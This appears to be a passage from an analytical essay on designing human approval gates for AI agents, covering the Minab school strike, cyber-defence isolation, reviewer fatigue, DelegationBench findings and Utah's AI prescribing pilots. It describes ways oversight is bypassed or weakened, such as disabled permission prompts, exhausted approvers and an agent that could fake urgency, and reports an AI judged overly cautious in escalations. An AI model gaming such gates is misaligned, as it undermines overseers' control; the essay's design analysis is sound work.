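They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and recommend which unit and weapon to use. Commanders can choose a target and a way to attack it on one screen, where they used to consult eight or nine systems. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, although accounts differ on whether it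 helped generate target lists or only summarised documents.

The military argues that speed gave Iran less time to rebuild or respond. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI helped commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". But by July he was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and the fighting was still going on in late November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also warned that people had very little time to check that each target was legitimate.

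A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though that isn't how long a reviewer had for each, because many people worked at once and had chosen many of the targets beforehand. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally confirm targets like these during the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But with so many to confirm in that time, the review of each target may have become a formality.

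### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, identified by name 157 people who were killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same figures and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry's findings by November 26.

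The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although for years satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

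AI's role is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the target list, and thought that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. In September, Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the Pentagon inquiry, who said that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

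These accounts are partly compatible, since people may have failed to update the record and others may then have trusted software that relied on it. The evidence for the outdated record is strong because several accounts agree on it and the satellite images are public. The evidence for overreliance on AI comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished report. None of these accounts describes software launching the strike without human approval.

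More review time would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources other than the database. A reviewer who spent an hour on the same outdated record would have had little reason to doubt it, so λ, the rate at which people find faults in the earlier formula's terms, would have been close to zero. But an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

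There was also less reason to hurry over this target than over most, because a building can't be moved the way a missile launcher can. Soldiers leave their bases when the bombing starts, so a commander might want a surprise attack to hit everything at once. That could justify striking a barracks early, but not skipping the check that it is still a barracks.

A delay of a few hours could have saved lives even if nobody had found the error. Airwars reports that the school was already sending children home because of the war, but that many parents had half an hour's notice or less. The building might have been nearly empty by that afternoon.

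Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and started using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This check could raise λ without slowing most strikes, if reviewers had time to look at what it flagged.

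### When inaction is the irreversible choice

In cyber defence, waiting can do more permanent damage than acting. Suppose a security agent finds malware on one computer and proposes to disconnect that part of the company's network. If the number of infected computers doubles every five minutes, it will reach 64 after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour. If a second approver takes ten minutes to answer, the number quadruples in that time.

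When attackers are stealing and encrypting a company's files, a strict approval gate on disconnecting the network would prevent a brief interruption at the risk of a permanent loss. Staff can reconnect a network in minutes, but they cannot recall stolen data, and they may lose the encrypted files if they have no good backup.

The shipping company Maersk came close to such a loss in June 2017, when malware called NotPetya wiped computers across its worldwide network. Maersk needed the data that controls who can log in to which machines, but the attack had destroyed nearly every copy. One copy survived on a computer in Ghana because a power cut had taken that computer offline before the malware could reach it.

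Disconnection can also do harm. A hospital that cuts off its own network may lose access to patients' records, and an attacker could fake the signs of an infection to trick a company into disconnecting its own systems. So a company might let the agent isolate an office laptop immediately but require a person's approval before it isolates a system that patients depend on. That person would have to be on call, because the system would stay connected until they responded.

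Most approval gates treat waiting as the safe option. The action does not run unless someone approves it, and nobody has to justify a delay. That is sensible for deleting old records, which can wait a week, but not for an action that will no longer be possible by the time the approver answers. An approval request should include the deadline for acting and what will happen if nobody responds. The software should take that deadline from a source the agent can't alter, because an agent that could set its own deadlines could make every request look urgent.

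The harm from waiting is also easier to overlook than a disaster, so someone has to look for it. Strom and colleagues found their four patients because they had planned to look for delayed treatment. A company could similarly sample the requests that its gate refused or delayed each month and find out what happened next.

### Workarounds for slow procedures

People who can't wait often find a way around the delay. Hospital staff, for example, got around a limit on how many patient records they could have open by using colleagues' logins and giving orders aloud, and many programmers turn off their agent's permission prompts.

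Strom's alert also became less effective over time. Clinicians gave the desired response most often in the first three months, and the rate then declined steadily, though it was still above the comparison group's when the trial ended. Habituation is a weak explanation, because the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert did so only three or four times each on average. Colleagues may have told each other how to get past it, but the trial did not establish the cause.

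Nuclear forces may have done this too. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros because it did not want a safeguard from Washington to slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officials in Washington wrongly believed the codes were a barrier to launch.

A workaround can leave an organisation worse off than having no rule. When a doctor uses a colleague's login, the record names the wrong person and will mislead an investigator who relies on it.

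Because of workarounds, a stricter gate can also stop fewer harmful actions. Suppose a strict gate stops 80% of the harmful requests that reach it, but staff send 40% of all requests around it. It then stops 48% of the harmful ones. A lighter gate that stops only 60%, but that staff avoid just 5% of the time, stops 57%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that harmful requests are as likely to avoid the gate as sound ones. In practice, rushed requests are probably both more likely to avoid it and more likely to contain mistakes.)

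Technical controls can close some of these routes. If an agent has no credentials for the live database, a programmer can't give it access by turning off the approval prompt. But the programmer may copy the agent's command and run it by hand, so a company that closes a route should also find out why people were using it.

### Making it easier to stop than to start

Organisations can make an action hard to start but easy to stop. Two people might have to approve a deletion, for example, while any one of five can halt it. A quick halt can limit the damage from a bad approval without slowing approval.

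A halt may need to last only seconds to be useful. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

Giving more people the power to stop an action also leads to more mistaken stops. If n people watch independently, and each stops a share s of harmful actions, the chance that at least one of them stops a given harmful action is

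1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The same formula gives the chance of stopping a sound action if s is the share of sound actions each person stops. The table assumes each person stops 20% of harmful actions and 2% of sound ones.

| People who can stop an action | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |

If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, five people would stop about seven of them, along with 95 of the 990 sound actions. That may be acceptable if a stop means an hour's pause to investigate, but not if every stopped action has to go through the full approval process again. As with multiple approvers, the gain would be smaller if people miss the same problems.

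The power to stop an AI agent can be dangerous. An attacker who steals one employee's account could use it to stop the security agent from isolating an infected computer. One remedy is for a single person's halt to expire after a short time unless a second person confirms it. But if the halted action is irreversible, it could then run just because no second person was available, so the request should go to another approver instead.

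Stopping partway is not always safe either. An agent moving customer records from one database to another could leave some in neither if someone halts it at the wrong moment. The designer has to decide in advance at which points the agent can stop and what it should do if someone tries to halt it between those points.

### A safe holding state

A holding state is the state the system stays in while people decide. A good one prevents the harm without committing anyone to the irreversible step. A security agent could disconnect an infected computer from the network to stop the infection from spreading, but leave it switched on to preserve evidence. Hiding the car rental bookings before deleting them, as suggested earlier, works similarly.

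With a good holding state, the first step can be quick and only the final one needs to be slow. In the drug trial, the alert's holding state was to give no new drug, which was the wrong default for a patient who needed one. The hospital might have allowed a first dose while a pharmacist reviewed the rest of the course, if its doctors judged a single dose safe.

Some actions have no safe holding state. A country warned of incoming missiles can't pause them while it decides how to respond, although submarines that would survive the attack make it safer to wait. A holding state can also become more harmful over time. Keeping a computer isolated may cause little trouble for an hour, but after three days it may stop a company from paying its staff. A temporary hold can turn into a permanent refusal if nobody is responsible for ending it, so each hold needs a named person to resolve it and a deadline.

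### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets someone act without the normal approval, and someone else reviews the action afterwards. The drug alert had two quick routes roughly like this: the clinician could phone a pharmacist or give pneumonia as the reason, which was accepted on the clinician's word. Even so, four patients waited too long for a drug or went without it. An override only helps if the person who needs approval recognises that the case is urgent, remembers the route and has time to use it.

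Overrides can also become routine. Admiral Felt's authority depended on losing contact with Washington, which happened every day. A rule that lets an agent proceed if nobody answers within ten minutes has the same flaw, because approvers sleep, eat lunch and sit in meetings. It would be safer to have a person declare the emergency and have the software call a second approver when the first doesn't answer.

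Attackers also look for emergency routes, as the Beanstalk theft showed. An organisation can limit this risk by letting the override do only what the emergency requires. For example, on-call staff might be able to disconnect any server without approval but not erase one. Some emergencies do call for an irreversible step, and for those the organisation might still require a quick call to a second person, as the hospitals did with their pharmacists.

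Review afterwards can't undo an irreversible action. It can discourage misuse and help people learn, but only if it happens soon and someone acts on the result. The Minab strike went through ordinary approval, not an override, but it shows how slow a review can be. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school had been hit. Nearly nine months later, the public still had no findings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a person or a machine decides.

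Reviewers can suffer from approval fatigue too. If a company handles 1,000 requests a week and staff override the gate for 5% of them, reviewing those 50 cases at 20 minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, and a busy reviewer will start to skim. If reviews are harsh, staff may hesitate to use the override in a real emergency. The company should record how often staff use the override and why. Frequent use for ordinary work suggests that the normal route is too slow, and the company can't fix that by punishing people who avoid it.

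## Deciding which actions need a costly approval

A company can weigh the benefits and harms of friction for each kind of action. Adding friction only where the benefits are greater can keep the normal route from becoming too slow.

### A cost rule

Suppose that a share p of requests are harmful, and that carrying one out causes a loss of L. Friction lowers the share of harmful requests that people approve by h, so it saves p·L·h per request on average. It also lowers the share of sound requests that people approve by s. If a sound action is worth B, that costs (1 − p)·B·s. Each request also takes approver time worth k and causes a delay that costs d. Friction pays when

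p·L·h > (1 − p)·B·s + k + d

In an invented case, one request in 1,000 is harmful. Friction cuts the approval rate for harmful requests from 80% to 40%, a drop (h) of 0.4, and the rate for sound requests from 98% to 96%, a drop (s) of 0.02. A sound action is worth $1,000, the approver's time costs $50 and the delay costs $500.

| Per request | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
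| Harm avoided | $4,000 | $4 |
| Sound actions lost | $20 | $20 |
| Approver's time | $50 | $50 |
| Delay | $500 | $500 |
| Net result | $3,430 gained | $566 lost |

Friction breaks even here when the loss L is about $1.4 million. Most of its cost comes from the delay. If waiting cost nothing, friction would be worthwhile for any loss above about $175,000, so a company should find out which of its actions are urgent before it decides how strict to be.

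Some kinds of friction are cheap enough to use much more widely. In the classroom experiment by Tao and colleagues, requiring a written reason cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Writing the reason took about 22 seconds, which costs about 61 cents at $100 an hour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the requirement doesn't cause any sound requests to be rejected, it would be worth the cost when a harmful action would lose more than about $2,500. The effect may be much smaller when bad requests are rare. If the reduction were only two points, the loss would have to exceed about $30,000.

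The rule compares approval with friction to approval without it, so a company must also decide whether to allow the action at all. In the $10 million case, approvers still let through 40% of harmful requests after the company adds friction, which leaves an expected loss of $4,000 per request. A sound action is worth only $1,000, so the company would do better to forbid the action or reduce the possible loss. If a tested backup cut L to $100,000, friction would save only $40 per request, less than it costs.

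### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

Few companies know p, but they can calculate how high it must be for friction to be worth its cost. In the example, with a loss of $10 million, the threshold is about one harmful request in 7,000. A company that thinks its agent makes harmful requests more often than that doesn't need a better estimate of p to justify the friction.

Showing that p is lower takes a lot of data. The chance of seeing no harmful requests among n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/p. So the company would need to check roughly 21,000 requests and find none harmful before it could be fairly confident that p was below one in 7,000. A new model or kind of task could then change p and make the old count a poor guide. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, can help a company measure h, but not p, because the company chooses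 how many errors to plant.

The rule also fails when nobody can set an upper limit on L. Suppose an agent proposes to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the possible loss is unlimited, any friction that helps at all will pass the test, even a ten-year wait. Refusing some actions could also lead to an unlimited loss, in which case both sides of the comparison are infinite and the rule gives no answer. Using a very large finite guess for L helps little, because the result then depends almost entirely on the guess.

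For such actions, a company can limit what the agent can do, for example by giving it no access to the weights, and decide separately who may change that limit. An average is also misleading for a loss that would bankrupt the company, because the company couldn't make the money back on later requests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The rule counts only the drawbacks of delay, but waiting can also be valuable if the approver will know more later. Economists call this option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies it for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) summarises the result that people who ignore what they may learn later underestimate the benefit of preserving the land, and so are too inclined to build at once.

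An invented example shows why. An agent proposes to delete an archive, which would save $1,000 in storage. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the records, in which case they would be worth $8,000. It will know within a year whether it needs them, and waiting that year would reduce the saving by $100.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $1,000 |
| Keep permanently | $800 |
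| Wait a year, then decide | $1,610 |

An approver who compares only the top two rows will delete the archive and save $900. An approver who waits for more information will still delete it 90% of the time, but will keep it in the 10% of cases where it turns out to be worth $8,000. Waiting yields $1,610 on average, so the information is worth $710 more than deleting the archive without it. Once someone has deleted the archive, the same information is worth nothing. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the difference between what later information is worth after waiting and what it is worth after deleting, which here is $710.

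Irreversibility alone doesn't create option value. If the company will learn nothing during the year, waiting just costs it $100. The value of waiting depends on λ, the rate at which people find faults, and on whether finding one would change the decision.

Fisher and Hanemann also extend the argument to cases where failing to act is the irreversible choice. In their example, if a lake is polluted for too long, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean. Option value then favours treating the town's sewage early, because the town can stop treatment later. The same reasoning supports letting a security agent disconnect an infected laptop at once.

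Their model assumes that information arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does. But at an approval gate, some information comes only from trying a reversible step first, such as hiding records before deleting them.

### Turan's model of limited attention

The cost rule treats each request separately, but all requests draw on the same person's attention. A company that adds an approval step for one action may make the approver less careful with all the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose.

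In the simulation, a guard made up of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

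Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones run automatically, but sending too many wears the reviewer out. Turan varied the cut-off score to find the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
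|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and the simulation involved no human reviewers. The simulated reviewer never recovers, though a person might after a break. Turan states that the pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so the result can't be evidence that real approvers behave this way. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

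Rates of 64% and 72% would be a poor target for a real company. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as needing approval or blocking, which may be why the best rates were close to that share. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the best rate could be far lower.

The benefit of requiring fewer approvals also depends on the guard being able to pick out safe actions. If its scores were no better than chance, the best policy in this model would be to send everything to the reviewer, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, and nobody catches those that run automatically.

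Overload is also a security problem, because someone who wants a harmful action approved may benefit from a tired approver. Companies therefore have another reason to keep routine requests away from the people who approve their most dangerous actions.

### Disagreement about which actions are risky

Sorting actions is hard partly because people disagree about the right answer. Turan had three raters label the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One rater called 87 actions safe and another only 45.

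These raters were language models, which Turan had told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The instructions caused some of the disagreement, so the figure doesn't show how much three engineers would disagree.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026), a later test of when AI agents should ask before acting, used human labelers. Three computer science students labeled 156 short scenarios in which the agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, was 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 across all four responses. The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios, about half.

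Three students are a small group, and the scenarios did not come from their own work. People who know a company's systems might agree more. But the students had a full description of each case and no deadline, so a busy employee may find real actions even harder to sort.

Some disagreement was about how much freedom a request gives the agent. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to review the calendar for conflicts. Across 12 pairs of this kind, the share of student votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the user had not asked for the action. For the ten AI models that Pochampally tested, the rate of acting fell much further, by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students apparently thought users would often welcome a little initiative.

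Other pairs changed whether the agent could undo the action. In one pair, the request is to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Models acted 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made much less difference, lowering no model's rate of acting by more than 17 points. This is worrying because nobody can take back information that others have read. However, each feature was tested with only 12 pairs, and some pairs changed more than one thing.

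A list of risky words can often agree with people's judgments and still miss important differences between actions. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that asked for permission when certain words appeared, and it agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs in which one important feature changed. Pochampally designed the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high agreement score can be misleading. A company that sends every command containing "delete" to an approver could stop someone from deleting a temporary file but miss a harmless-looking script that wipes a database.

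Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is also risky. In Pochampally's tests, every model asked the user less often when carrying out tasks with tools than when judging an action it was shown. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but 4.2% of its tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a company can't assume that an agent will stop and ask for permission just because it gives sensible answers about when to ask.

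The models did far better when someone had written down the rule. When an explicit policy determined whether to act or ask, three of them chose correctly at least 97% of the time, with Pochampally weighting the two kinds of case equally. Those policies were artificial and had clear answers, but the result still suggests that people should settle the disagreement beforehand, give the agent a rule, and have software enforce it wherever possible.

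### Limits set in advance

People can set limits in advance by approving a range of actions once, so that the agent asks only before acting outside that range. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this range a "delegation envelope". Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Anything else, such as an international flight, goes to a person.

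The limits also cover how the agent decides. It has to use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. The envelope can let it hold a fare, which it can later release, without letting it buy the ticket. Armesto and Kolb similarly suggest letting a security agent isolate a computer without letting it delete data. If the agent has to stop just before the irreversible step, it can still do most of the work, and a person decides whether to take that step.

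Setting limits can take much less time than approving each action. If a manager spends three minutes on each of 400 rebookings, approval takes 20 hours a month. Writing and testing good limits might take two days, and the manager would then review only the exceptions. The limits also stay the same when the manager is tired.

The disadvantage is that a mistake in the limits affects every action they cover. A manager who approves one expensive ticket by accident loses money once, but if someone types a cap of $2,000 instead of $200, the agent can overspend on every trip. Actions that are each within the limit can also add up to something nobody intended. At $200 extra each, 400 rebookings would cost $80,000 without any of them going over the cap, so the company needs a monthly limit too.

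Armesto and Kolb point out that actions allowed separately may be forbidden in combination. For example, a company may let someone draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. Checking each step separately would miss a violation, so the software has to track the whole sequence, including who or what carried out the earlier steps.

Their paper is a proposal with no experiment, and Yan's participants did poorly when they set rules of this kind. But a specialist who writes limits for a whole company has more time and knowledge than those participants had. Company-wide limits should also be harder to override, so that an employee in a hurry can't approve an exception with one click.

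Individual approval remains useful when circumstances vary too much for a good rule, or when an action is too rare to be worth writing one for. A company that deletes a customer database once a year might as well have two people examine the request.

### Tiers on agent platforms

Agent platforms already combine limits with approvals. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, declined some high-risk tasks and asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch it work. Watching suits tasks where many small steps matter, but the user has to keep paying attention and react before a harmful step finishes.

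Other platforms let people do more than accept or refuse. With Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a developer can ask the user for confirmation or hand control back so that the user can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing can preserve the sound part of a request. If an agent proposes to delete live and test bookings, the approver can limit the deletion to the test ones. This lowers s in the cost rule, because people lose fewer sound actions when they refuse harmful ones.

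These tiers depend on how actions are categorized. If a company requires approval every time an agent uses its deletion tool, approvers will see requests to delete temporary files alongside those to delete customer records. If it exempts the tool, nobody will see either. The software needs to check the target, the number of records and whether a working backup exists, all of which affect L.

Singapore's guidance on AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour. The last category is useful because a company can't list every dangerous action beforehand. An agent that normally deletes ten rows a day and proposes to delete 40,000 should have to wait for approval, even if each deletion is within its limits.

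### Staged review in Utah

A company can also begin with strict review and relax it as an agent builds a track record. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicine, and has temporarily lifted some state rules to allow it. Doctronic and Legion Health use AI to renew existing prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

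| Company | Early review | Next stage | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of 191 drugs | A physician reviews every renewal | Physicians check 10% of cases | Random samples |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the pharmacy gets them | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards | Random monthly samples |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Physicians review decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Weekly samples |

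Legion's pilot has to meet a target before each reduction in human review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time in the early stage and more than 99% in the next. Some cases always go to a clinician, including those with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, and any patient can ask for a human review. The AI can't change a dose or renew a controlled drug at any stage.

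Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer disagreed, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious.

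Doctronic's own physicians supplied these figures, and the state has started an independent review. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's first threshold, although the two companies may measure agreement differently. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a second physician might not meet a 98% threshold either. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it.

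Doctors' groups have objected to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that in April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's programme, which the board said it had learned about only after the system was live. The American College of Physicians argued that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is a strong objection to deciding which requests need a physician's approval by how routine they look, because the request that seems most routine may be the one where a physician would have asked a useful question.

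Utah has kept some protection for patients if the review fails. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service can't exclude its liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output. This liability gives the company a financial reason to find its own mistakes, though it can't undo an injury.

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in Legion's first 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same 3/n calculation. With no serious errors, the upper limit would be about 0.24% after 1,250 cases, and 3% after Nolla's first 100 patients. These limits may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using, but not for an action that could kill someone.

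Sampling has a similar weakness. If physicians check a random 10% of cases, they will miss a single harmful prescription 90% of the time. If the AI makes the same mistake with 20 patients, the chance that at least one of them appears in the sample is about 88%. Sampling therefore works well for repeated faults that do limited damage each time. It would be a poor safeguard for an agent that could destroy a company's only copy of its records, because a single missed mistake could cause a permanent loss.

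An agent's track record also applies only to the system that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to physicians who found its AI too cautious by tuning it to approve more renewals. That may well be an improvement, but the tuned system could make errors that the earlier one did not. A company that relaxes review in stages should return to an earlier stage after a significant change to the model, its instructions or the tasks it handles. If the company updates the model every two months, it may never collect enough cases to justify relaxing review of the most dangerous actions.
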